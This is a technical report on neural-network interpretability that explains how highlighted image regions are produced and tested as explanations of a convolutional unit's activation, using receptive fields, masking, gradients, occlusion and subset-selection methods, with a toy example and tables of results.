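# Testing whether a highlighted part of an image is what a neural network unit responds to

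## What does it mean to say that a unit responds to part of an image?

An image network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and computes an output, such as the name of the object in it. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, whose constants come from training on example pictures. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks, and much of it examines one unit at a time. A unit is any part of the network whose output can be read as one number per image, called its activation. A common way to explain a unit is to take an image on which its activation is high and highlight the part that supposedly made it high, such as a dog's face but not the lawn. The highlighted part, which can be made up of pixels, patches or larger regions, is called a subset explanation.

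Researchers use these highlights to label units ("dog face"), and people use the labels to audit and edit models, for instance by switching off a unit that seems to track something it should not. If the highlight is wrong, the label probably is too, leading an auditor to clear the wrong unit or an engineer to switch off the wrong one.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes in the input and returns a single number. This includes a neuron, a weighted sum of neurons, or a sparse autoencoder latent. A latent is one feature in a dictionary trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. This report focuses on an older and simpler case, a unit in a convolutional network.

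### Convolution and activation maps

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and usually sets negative results to zero. A 5×5 filter on a colour image covers 5×5×3 = 75 values at a time, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue component (Le and Borji, 2017, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*). The filter uses the same 75 weights at every position, so it produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever the local pattern matches the weights. This grid is called an activation map, and it forms one channel of the layer's output. The next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of maps.

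Real layers are large. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studies networks whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a 13×13 map.

An activation map records where on the grid a unit's output was high. Laying the map over the image doesn't show which pixels made the output high, because every position in a deep layer depends on a large patch of the image, and the pixels responsible may lie anywhere in that patch. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021), which presents a visualisation tool, more or less stops at this overlay, describing activation maps as showing which regions of the image cause a neuron to activate.

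### The pixels that can matter at all

That patch is the theoretical receptive field: the region of the input that can affect a unit at all, given the architecture. Changing a pixel outside it leaves the activation exactly as it was. Its width follows from the width k of each layer's filter and the layer's stride s, the number of places the filter moves between stops. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

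r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

The sum runs over the layers l, and the product of strides is 1 for the first layer. Three layers of 3×3 filters with stride 1 give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is the 7×7 field used as the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the two later layers each add 4 and the width becomes 11.

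In an early layer, the receptive field provides a useful check without an experiment, because an explanation that highlights pixels outside the field is wrong. The check rules out little late in a deep network, where fields are large. For the final feature map, Araujo and colleagues list field widths of 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, and they note that in the newest networks on their list the field usually covers the entire image.

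The region that has a measurable effect, the empirical receptive field, is usually much smaller than the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues took the images that most strongly activated a unit, covered each one with an 11×11-pixel patch at about 5,000 different places, and measured how much the activation changed each time. They then centred the results on the position of the highest activation and averaged them. In the network trained on scenes, the receptive fields for the pooled output of the fifth layer (pooling merges neighbouring positions) had a theoretical width of 195 pixels and a measured width of 72 ± 20 pixels. In the first layer, the two widths were nearly equal, at 19 and 17.8 pixels.

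Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the gap by showing that a pixel in the middle of the field can influence the unit along far more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the width of the influential area grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows in direct proportion to it. They call this influential area the "effective" receptive field, but Le and Borji use the same phrase for the theoretical one.

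### Which number is being explained

A 13×13 map holds 169 numbers, so "the unit's activation" may mean the value at one position, the largest value on the map, or the mean. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to synthesising images that excite parts of a network, treats a neuron at a single position and a whole channel as separate targets. Practice varies even within a paper. Zhou and colleagues centre their receptive fields on the position of the maximum, but rank images for a whole layer by the sum of activations over all positions.

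How much of a channel's response a region accounts for can depend heavily on how the response is measured. Suppose an image contains two dogs, and the channel outputs 10 at one position on the left dog, 9 at one position on the right dog, and 0 at the other 167. If the left dog is covered, the activation at its position drops from 10 to 0, a loss of 100%. The channel's maximum drops from 10 to 9, a loss of 10%, and its mean drops from 19/169 to 9/169, a loss of about 53%. All three figures are correct, but a researcher who finds the region with one measure and tests it with another is testing a different response from the one used to find it.

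### Masks, fills and recovery

Write f(x) for the chosen number on image x. To show or hide part of the image, a researcher needs a mask m, which gives every pixel or region a value from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept), and a fill b, which takes the place of whatever the mask hides. The altered image is

x_m = m·x + (1 − m)·b

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use this form in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* with an average colour as the fill, and they also try noise and blur. Most of the early work applied the formula to class scores, the network's final outputs, but it doesn't require them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) state their version in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* for any single-number output, including an activation in the middle of the network.

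Raw activations are hard to compare between units, since one unit may range up to 3 and another up to 300. Recovery puts them on a common scale:

recovery = (f(x_m) − f(b)) / (f(x) − f(b))

Here f(b) is the activation when the whole image is fill. Recovery is 0 when the kept part produces the same activation as fill alone, and 1 when it produces the same activation as the full image.

A made-up unit shows how this works. Let e1 and e2 stand for two eyes, n for a nose and w for a written caption, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not, and let

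f = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2)

One eye adds 8, and a second eye adds nothing more. A nose adds 4, a caption subtracts 6, and the constant −2 keeps the unit at zero when the evidence is weak. Nobody trained this unit, but we can see its whole formula, so there is no dispute about what it responds to.

On an image with both eyes, the nose and no caption, f = 8 + 4 − 2 = 10. On pure fill, f = 0. Keeping only the first eye gives f = 8 − 2 = 6, a recovery of 0.6. Removing only the first eye from the full image leaves f at 10, a recovery of 1, because the second eye is still there. The first eye therefore looks important in the first test but irrelevant in the second.

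Recovery can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage. In one example from Fong and colleagues, a kept region of about 15% of the image produced a higher class score than the whole image did. For the toy unit on a captioned face, f is 4 with the caption and 10 without it, so hiding the caption gives a recovery of 2.5. The ratio is also unreliable when f(x) and f(b) are close, because the denominator is then near zero. In that case, there is nothing that masking can explain.

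### Four claims in one highlight

Suppose a method highlights the first eye, and somebody concludes that the unit "responds to" it. That conclusion could mean any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

It could mean that the eye is sufficient, so the eye alone keeps the activation high. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that holds the output at or above a threshold when everything else is masked. The result depends on the threshold, since the toy unit's first eye passes at 5 but fails at 8. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives a probabilistic definition for classifiers, in which a set of features is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same with high probability when those features are fixed and the others are drawn from a distribution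 that depends on them. Both definitions have to take the size of the set into account, because the whole image passes trivially whenever there is a response to explain.

The claim could also be that the eye is necessary, so that the activation falls without it. This is false for the toy unit. Fong and Vedaldi treat sufficiency and necessity as separate optimisation problems, with a "preservation game" to find the smallest part that keeps the score up and a "deletion game" to find the smallest part whose removal brings it down. The two games give different answers whenever an image contains redundant evidence, such as a second eye. Carter and colleagues allow for this with a method that can return several non-overlapping subsets of one input, each sufficient by itself. They also object to explanations by removal, because a part whose loss lowers the output may have its effect only in combination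 with everything around it, and so does not explain the output by itself.

Saying that a unit responds to an eye also makes a claim about which property of the highlighted region matters. The highlighted pixels contain an eye, but they also contain a dark disc, a curved edge and a patch of brown, and masking the region hides all of these at once. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units by how well their activation maps overlap with annotated objects, parts and textures. It labelled one unit in a scene-recognition network "crosswalk", where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Both descriptions can fit a highlighted crosswalk, but only "horizontal lines" also fits a set of window blinds. The toy unit avoids this ambiguity only because its formula contains the word "eye".

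A label also predicts how a unit will respond to images that nobody has masked yet. Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts the response to certain inputs, and they measure its faithfulness by how often the prediction is wrong. By that definition, a highlight on a single image barely counts as an explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that activates on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but does not activate on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" misses the cat, and "animal" wrongly includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Pet" fits all six pictures, but someone who had only one dog picture, with the dog highlighted, couldn't tell which of the three labels was right. The label "eye" can fail in the same way for the toy unit, since a captioned picture with one visible eye and no nose gives f = 8 − 6 − 2 = 0.

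### Why a sensible-looking region is not evidence

When a method highlights the dog's face in a picture of a dog, most people feel that it has worked. Fong and colleagues complain that the field has relied on this feeling, validating many highlights after the fact by showing that they line up with the objects in the picture. But a person who approves the highlight is comparing it with their own knowledge of dogs, not with what the unit computes. For the layer with 256 channels, a neat outline of the dog would look equally sensible as the explanation of every channel, even though the channels do not all compute the same thing.

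Asking more people does not solve this problem. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. This is a fair test of whether a phrase fits the patches, but the patches came from the activation map, and raters could not tell whether the contents of those patches had caused the unit to activate.

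Intuition has also been wrong in cases that someone checked. In *Feature Visualization*, a synthesised image for one unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of synthesised images included some without eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better interpretation. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with much the same colour and texture as fur.

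Fong and Vedaldi describe an example that involves a class score rather than a hidden unit. An earlier method had highlighted a truck's back bumper as evidence for the class "truck", which seemed plausible. When they obscured a box over the bumper, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The network could therefore classify the picture as a truck without the bumper, which nobody could have learned from the highlight alone. The rise does not prove that the bumper counted against the class, since the obscured patch may have had an effect of its own.

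## How do methods choose which part to show?

The method that highlighted the truck's back bumper works by passing a signal backwards through the network. When Fong and Vedaldi ran their own method on the same picture, it highlighted the truck's upper half. The two methods can disagree without either having a bug, because they compute different quantities and display both as a bright patch on a photograph.

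Most methods work in one of five ways: they enlarge the unit's activation map, pass a signal back from the unit to the pixels, cover small patches and measure how the unit's response changes, optimise a mask, or strip pixels away until little is left. Researchers built some of these methods for hidden units, but many published results concern class scores and do not establish how well a method works on a hidden unit.

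### Enlarging the activation map

Bau and colleagues take the most direct route in Network Dissection. They run every image of a large annotated collection through the network and record each unit's activation map. For unit k, they then set a threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

On a 13×13 map, an average of 0.85 positions per image reach the threshold T_k. To get from this coarse grid to the pixels, the method places each value at the centre of its receptive field, fills in the values between the centres by bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the nearest values), and highlights every pixel whose value reaches T_k. Because the threshold is relative to the unit's own range, practically every unit gets highlights, whether or not it responds to anything a person could name.

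To label a unit, Bau and colleagues compare its highlights with human outlines of a concept across the whole image collection. They divide the area that the two share by the area that either covers, and count the unit as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since highlights and outlines of equal total area need to overlap on only about 8% of that area. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking.

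Like any activation map, the highlight shows where the unit fires but doesn't identify the pixels that made it fire. The procedure assumes that those pixels lie near the centre of the receptive field. This is somewhat plausible, because central pixels can reach the unit along the most paths, but the procedure doesn't check it. The size of the highlight also depends partly on the grid spacing. In AlexNet, neighbouring positions in the fifth layer have centres 16 pixels apart, so a single high value surrounded by zeros becomes a patch less than 32 pixels wide, even if the unit responds to an area about twice as wide.

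### Passing a signal back from the unit

Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training networks, can also compute how much a tiny change in each pixel would change an output. These rates of change make up the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient of a class score to rank an image's pixels by their influence on that score. For each pixel, they took the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels, and they displayed the results as a map. The computation takes a single backward pass.

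For a hidden unit, the signal starts at the unit instead of the class score. If the method explains a channel's maximum, the signal starts at the position of that maximum. If it explains the mean of a 13×13 map, the signal starts at all 169 positions, each with a weight of 1/169. The signal then travels back layer by layer. At a convolution, it passes through the same weights in reverse. At a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, it returns only to the position that supplied that value.

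Simonyan and colleagues show that an earlier method, the deconvolutional network, follows the same rules everywhere except at the ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. Guided backpropagation is a hybrid that also differs at this step. Write x for the value that entered the ReLU on the way forward, and g for the signal that reaches it on the way back:

| Method | Signal passed further back | x = 3, g = −5 | x = −1, g = 4 | x = 2, g = 6 |
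|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | g if x > 0, otherwise 0 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolutional network | g if g > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if x > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The gradient stops wherever the ReLU was off, because a tiny change there would have made no difference. The deconvolutional network ignores whether the ReLU was on and blocks negative signals, so it can highlight pixels that had no influence on the unit in this image. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in both cases. It tends to give sharper pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of the activation. Fong and colleagues cite work in which some backward methods produced the same map whichever output neuron they were supposed to explain.

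Even the true gradient can be misread. If the inputs of the made-up face unit, f = max(0, 8·max(e1, e2) + 4n − 6w − 2), vary smoothly between 0 and 1, then an image with a nose (n = 1), no caption (w = 0), one eye in full view (e1 = 1) and the other slightly shaded (e2 = 0.9) gives f = 10. The gradient is 8 for the first eye, 0 for the second, 4 for the nose and −6 for the caption. In a map of gradient magnitudes, like the one Simonyan and colleagues use, the nose would be dimmer than the blank strip where a caption could go.

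Fong and Vedaldi make a related objection. If f is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so it cannot show what distinguishes one image from another. They suggest taking the derivative with respect to the mask instead. When the fill is zero, this amounts to multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value. On the toy face this gives 8, 0, 4 and 0, so the absent caption now gets 0.

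Both versions describe tiny changes around a single image. The method of integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image x′ to the real one, usually a straight line, and assigns pixel i the value

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These values add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide the whole response among the pixels. Suppose the path for the toy face starts from a blank image. The unit stays at zero for the first sixth of the way, so the first eye gets 8 × 5/6 = 6.67 and the nose gets 4 × 5/6 = 3.33, for a total of 10. Now suppose the path starts from an image containing only a caption, where f is also 0. The eye gets 4.44, the nose 2.22, and the disappearance of the caption 3.33. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the change from a different starting image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong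 and Commey (2026) argue that every method depends on choices like this and that a heatmap means little unless its maker reports them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the derivative with a rule for sharing. It starts with the output value as the "relevance" and hands it back in proportion to what each lower unit contributed. In its basic form, if unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j with weight w_ij, then

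R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_h a_h·w_hj) · R_j

The sum in the denominator includes every input to unit j and the unit's constant. For the toy face, the eye receives 8, the nose 4 and the constant −2. The total stays at 10 only if it includes the constant's share, which corresponds to no pixel. Sarpong and Commey note that a common version of the rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constants, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

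Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted this method to hidden channels. In their main examples, they started the relevance at a class, such as "dog", and kept only the relevance that passed through a chosen channel, such as one that seems to respond to fur. They then used the resulting map to mask each example image so that only the relevant parts showed. On a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map highlighted mainly the bird's head, while the maps for single channels separated a red spot and a black eye from dotted plumage on the torso.

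However, a position in these maps can be bright either because it raised the channel's activation or because the class score depended heavily on the channel there. Achtibat and colleagues want to include both effects because, they argue, the network does not always use a channel on the images that activate it most. For someone who wants to know only what the channel responds to, the relevance should start at the channel itself, so that the class score does not affect the map.

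All of these methods give a number for every pixel, and a further step is needed to turn the numbers into a region. To locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, modelled the colours of each, and used a segmentation algorithm to draw the boundary. They added the segmentation because the map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object. This was sensible for their purpose, but the final outline depends on the colours in the photograph as well as the network's sensitivity, so it may fit a dog closely because of the segmentation.

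### Covering patches and measuring the change

The most direct approach is to cover part of the image and measure how the unit's activation changes. Zhou and colleagues used this approach to measure the empirical receptive fields of hidden units in two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000, roughly half scenes and half objects.

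They then made about 5,000 copies of each chosen image, each with one randomised 11×11-pixel patch pasted over a different position. The positions were 3 pixels apart, so neighbouring patches overlapped heavily. They recorded how much the activation changed at each position to make what they call a discrepancy map for each image. Before averaging the maps, they centred each one on the unit's highest activation, because the object might be on the left in one image and on the right in another.

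The measured fields fell further and further behind the theoretical ones with depth (widths in pixels):

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, pooled | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Second, pooled | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Third | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Fourth | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Fifth, pooled | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

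In the fifth layer of the scene network, a square 72 pixels wide covers about 14% of the area of one 195 pixels wide. The two networks have almost identical field sizes at every depth, although they learned different tasks from different pictures. This suggests that average field size depends more on the architecture than on the training task. Field sizes also vary more within deeper layers, so by the fifth layer the average is a poor guide to any single unit.

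An empirical receptive field is measured for a unit, not for any one image. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) used the same procedure with the top 25 images per unit in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, and they describe how to turn the field into a highlight on a single image. They place a copy of the field at each position of the activation map, multiply it by the activation there, add up all the copies, and keep the pixels that reach at least 50% of the highest total. This improves on plain enlargement because the size and shape of the patch come from a measurement. But that measurement takes 125,000 runs of the network per unit, at about 5,000 copies of each of the 25 images. Because it is an average over those images, it would not reveal whether the unit responded to something unusual in the image being highlighted.

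To explain a single image, a researcher can use that image's own discrepancy map before any averaging. The map shows very local necessity, meaning that the activation changes when one spot alone is hidden. When both eyes are visible to the toy unit, covering either one leaves f at 10, so the map would show the nose and neither eye. Methods that cover one patch at a time cannot detect that two distant patches matter jointly. They can also miss a large object, such as a sofa, if a small patch hides too little of it to change the activation. A larger patch would help with the sofa but blur the position of a lamp beside it.

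### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi get around this by varying the whole mask at once. Their deletion game looks for the mask m that minimises

λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f(x_m)

where ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount hidden. The preservation game minimises

λ·‖m‖₁ − f(x_m)

where ‖m‖₁ is the total amount kept. Both start from some initial mask and improve it by repeated gradient steps. The number λ sets the price of area, and the answer can depend heavily on it.

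In the toy face with two fully visible eyes and a nose, suppose each part has an area of 1. At λ = 3, the best preservation mask keeps one eye and the nose, while the best deletion mask hides both eyes. So the two games highlight different parts of the same face for the same unit and the same λ. At λ = 5, the preservation mask keeps only one eye, and the deletion mask hides nothing. The choice of eye is arbitrary and in practice would depend on where the search began.

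A free choice of mask also gives the optimiser room to cheat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp artifacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole that it was supposed to find. Such patterns lower the score because the network reacts badly to them, and they say little about what it normally looks for. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse 28×28 mask and enlarge it, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and jitter the image slightly at each step so that the mask cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Their full objective for deletion is

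λ₁·‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E_τ[f(x_m, shifted by τ)]

where the middle term adds up how sharply the mask changes at each pixel u, and the last is the average activation over small random shifts τ.

There are now two prices to set, and Fong and colleagues point out that a response, an area and a degree of smoothness have no common unit in which to trade them off. Their solution is to fix the area first. For a fraction a of the image, an extremal perturbation is the mask that achieves the highest response among all sufficiently smooth masks of exactly that area:

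m_a = argmax f(x_m), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a·(number of pixels)

The explanation is then the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen level f₀:

a* = min { a : f(x_{m_a}) ≥ f₀ }

To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. This pushes the mask towards the required area and its values towards zero or one. They also describe a deletion version, and a hybrid that maximises the response to the kept part minus the response to the rest of the image.

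In principle, no mask smaller than an extremal mask reaches f₀. This guarantee covers only smooth masks, and it depends on the optimiser finding the best mask of each area, which gradient steps on a neural network cannot ensure. In most of their experiments, Fong and colleagues also tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. If such a search returns 20%, it shows at most that the masks found at 5% and 10% did not reach f₀.

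The definition applies to hidden units, but the published masks over image regions all explain class scores. In one experiment inside the network, Fong and colleagues masked whole channels in a 528-channel layer and looked for the smallest number of channels that would preserve the class score, which was 25 in one example. This result could easily be mistaken for evidence about which pixels those channels depend on, but it only shows which channels the class score depends on.

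### Stripping pixels away

The last family of methods removes the least useful parts of an image first and shows what is left. Zhou and colleagues applied this to whole scenes before they studied single units. They divided an image into segments, repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal lowered the class score least, and stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. When the segments were outlined by hand, the simplified bedroom images still contained the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Zhou and colleagues cite as a precedent Keiji Tanaka's work on the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Tanaka simplified pictures step by step to find which features were needed to make a cell respond.

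Carter and colleagues turned the idea into a general algorithm for finding sufficient input subsets. For a hidden unit with a target activation τ, it works as follows:

1. Start with the full image. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, record the activation, and then permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the activation highest.
2. Repeat until every pixel is masked, keeping a list of the order.
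3. Go back to the fully masked image and restore pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the activation reaches τ. The restored pixels form one sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset for good and repeat the whole procedure on the rest of the image, until what is left can no longer reach τ.

Carter and colleagues continue step 2 after the activation has fallen below τ because it can rise above τ again as more pixels disappear, and stopping at the first fall would miss the smaller subset. They prove that removing any single pixel from a subset found this way drops the activation below τ. This doesn't guarantee that the subset is the smallest sufficient one in the image, because the search never revises earlier choices.

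On the toy face with two equal eyes, a nose and τ = 5, masking either eye leaves f at 10 and masking the nose leaves 6, so the algorithm masks an eye first, say the first eye. It then masks the nose, and finally the second eye. When it starts restoring parts, the second eye alone gives 6, which is above τ. The next round finds the first eye in the same way and leaves out the nose, which gives only 2 by itself. This describes the unit better than any of the earlier methods did, because it shows that either eye is enough.

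At τ = 8, the result is less informative. One eye is no longer enough, so the algorithm returns the second eye together with the nose. Only the first eye is left, which gives 6, so the algorithm stops. The first eye would have done just as well with the nose, but the subsets may not overlap and the nose is already taken. The algorithm returned the second eye with the nose, rather than the first, only because of the order in which the program breaks ties.

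This also happens with real networks. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that the remaining pixels for one classifier were concentrated along the bottom border of the images, and they traced the pattern to tie-breaking.

The algorithm is also slow. The number of network runs needed to find one subset grows with the square of the number of pixels. This is manageable for the 32×32 images in the 2020 paper, but a 299×299 image has 89,401 pixels and would need around 4 billion runs. For large images, the same paper introduces Batched Gradient SIS, which changes the algorithm's first step. It uses the gradient with respect to the mask to estimate, in one backward pass, how hiding each pixel would affect the output. It then masks 100 pixels at a time, choosing those whose removal should reduce the output least. This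 replaces the billions of runs with about 900 gradient computations, and a batch of 32 images took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

The subsets remain sufficient because the restoring step still checks the real output against τ, but they may be larger than necessary. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas masking a pixel is a large change. The estimate also treats the 100 pixels as if they acted independently. When either of two pixels can substitute for the other, both can have gradients near zero, and the algorithm may remove both at once.

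The restoring step works with any ranking of the pixels, so it can be used to compare families of methods. In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues applied it to rankings from integrated gradients, masking one feature at a time, and other methods, using a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews, with words in place of pixels. The other rankings needed considerably more words than backward selection to reach the same threshold, and often fell well short of it when limited to the same number of words. Backward selection has some advantage in this comparison because it is the only one of these methods designed to keep the output high as words are removed. Still, the result shows that features ranked high for sensitivity are not necessarily sufficient to produce a high output.

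All the published subsets in these two papers explain final outputs for text, DNA sequences and images, not hidden units. The algorithm also does not favour adjacent pixels. With image classifiers, it often returns scattered dots in which people cannot recognise anything.

### What each highlight claims

Because these methods work so differently, their results differ too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). Before testing a highlight, a researcher therefore needs to know which of the following claims it represents.

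| Family | What the highlight claims | What it assumes | What the published results explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged activation map | The unit fires here | The cause lies near the centre of the receptive field | Hidden channels |
| Gradient | The activation is locally sensitive to these pixels | Tiny changes are a good guide to large ones | Mostly class scores |
| Deconvolutional network, guided backpropagation | A modified backward signal from the unit is strong here | The altered ReLU rule still tracks the unit | Hidden units and class scores |
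| Integrated gradients, relevance propagation | These pixels receive this share of the response | The reference image or sharing rule is appropriate | Mostly class scores, with some work on hidden channels |
| Covered patches | Each of these spots is necessary by itself | No other part of the image can stand in for the covered one | Hidden units and class scores |
| Optimised mask, deletion | This region is jointly necessary | The search found a good mask, and the drop comes from lost content | Class scores |
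| Optimised mask, preservation | This region is sufficient | The search found a good mask, and the fill adds nothing | Class scores |
| Backward selection | These pixels are sufficient, and none of them is spare | The fill is neutral and the threshold is meaningful | Final outputs |

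## Does the unit's activation follow the selected part?

Two experiments can check a highlight directly. In a keep test, a researcher hides everything except the selected region and measures how much of the activation remains. In a removal test, they hide only the selected region and measure how much is lost. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers who work on text models call these quantities "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness". Both tests need only the unit's output, so they work for a hidden unit as well as for a class score. But a result such as "80% of the activation remained" means little until we know how much would have remained if the researcher had kept a different region of the same size.

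### Running the two tests

A fair version of the tests goes like this:

1. Choose the unit and the number that represents it: its activation at one position, the maximum of its map, or the mean.
2. Choose the area of the region and the fill. If the method returns a heatmap, select the highest-ranked pixels until they cover that area.
3. Measure the activation on the full image, f(x), on pure fill, f(b), with only the region kept, f(x_keep), and with only the region removed, f(x_rem).
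4. Convert the results to recovery. The share kept is the recovery with only the region visible, and the share lost is 1 minus the recovery with only the region removed.
5. Take the same measurements for control regions, which have the same area and a similar shape but do not depend on the explanation.
6. Repeat all this over many images and many units, and report the spread as well as the average.

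A highlight that explains the activation at one position should be tested at that position. If the test uses the channel's maximum over the whole image instead, a correct highlight can appear to fail. In a picture of two dogs, for example, the second dog can keep the maximum high when the first is hidden.

Controls prevent a researcher from crediting the highlight with an effect that any region would have had. Take the toy unit on a face with both eyes and the nose, where f = 10. Suppose that the explanation is the first eye, and that the controls are the second eye, the nose and a blank patch, all of equal area:

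| Region | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| First eye (the explanation) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second eye | 0.6 | 0 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blank patch | 0 | 0 |

In the keep test, keeping the first eye activates the unit more than keeping the nose or the blank patch, and as much as keeping the second eye. In the removal test, removing the first eye lowers activation no more than removing the blank patch. With M controls, a simple summary is (1 + the number of controls that score at least as well as the selected part) / (M + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 controls.

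Controls should also lie about as far from the centre of the unit's receptive field as the highlight does, because a highlight can easily affect the activation more than regions near the field's edge or outside it. Some controls should lie on the same object, since comparing a dog's face only with patches of lawn doesn't show that the face mattered more than the dog's back.

If the selected pixels are scattered, masking them leaves isolated pixels behind, and the network may respond to those as well as to the lost content. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses two controls for this problem in tests of class scores. One masks random pixels anywhere in the image. The other masks a random selection of the N pixels that an explanation ranks highest, which keeps the masking inside the same region but ignores the explanation's ranking within it.

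Recovery is unreliable when f(x) and f(b) are close. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), which compares six models for recognising whether a driver's eyes are open, therefore sets a minimum difference in advance and excludes images below it. For one normalised score, this left 49 of 500 images that were valid for all six models. A researcher can avoid such losses by testing a hidden unit only on images that activate it strongly, but the result then applies only to those images.

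The same paper illustrates why a large number of images can still be a small sample. Its data came from five people, and its tests compare the models person by person. The smallest p-value its exact two-sided test could return was therefore 0.0625, however large the difference between two models, and the paper treats these comparisons as exploratory. Similarly, a thousand images for each of five units provide good evidence about those five units but little about the other 251 channels in a layer of 256.

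### A removal test in a convolutional network

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran a removal test on hidden units in two types of classifier, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Both use a convolutional network to compare an image with prototypes, which are vectors copied from particular positions in training images. For each prototype, the classifier computes a map of similarity scores and passes on the highest score, so each prototype works like a channel summarised by its maximum. To show what a prototype responds to, both systems enlarge this map to the size of the image, though ProtoTree first sets every score except the highest to zero.

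Xu-Darme and colleagues compared this highlight with two alternatives that trace the signal back from the highest position. One, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and they multiplied the result by the input. The other, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for prototypes. They also included a random map as a control. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and divided the similarity at the original position by its starting value. These are the averages for prototypes shown on their own training images, with standard deviations; a lower number means that more of the similarity disappeared:

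| Classifier | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped bird photographs | 0.39 ± 0.18 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.31 ± 0.14 | 0.77 ± 0.23 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped bird photographs | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.22 | 0.78 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.08 |

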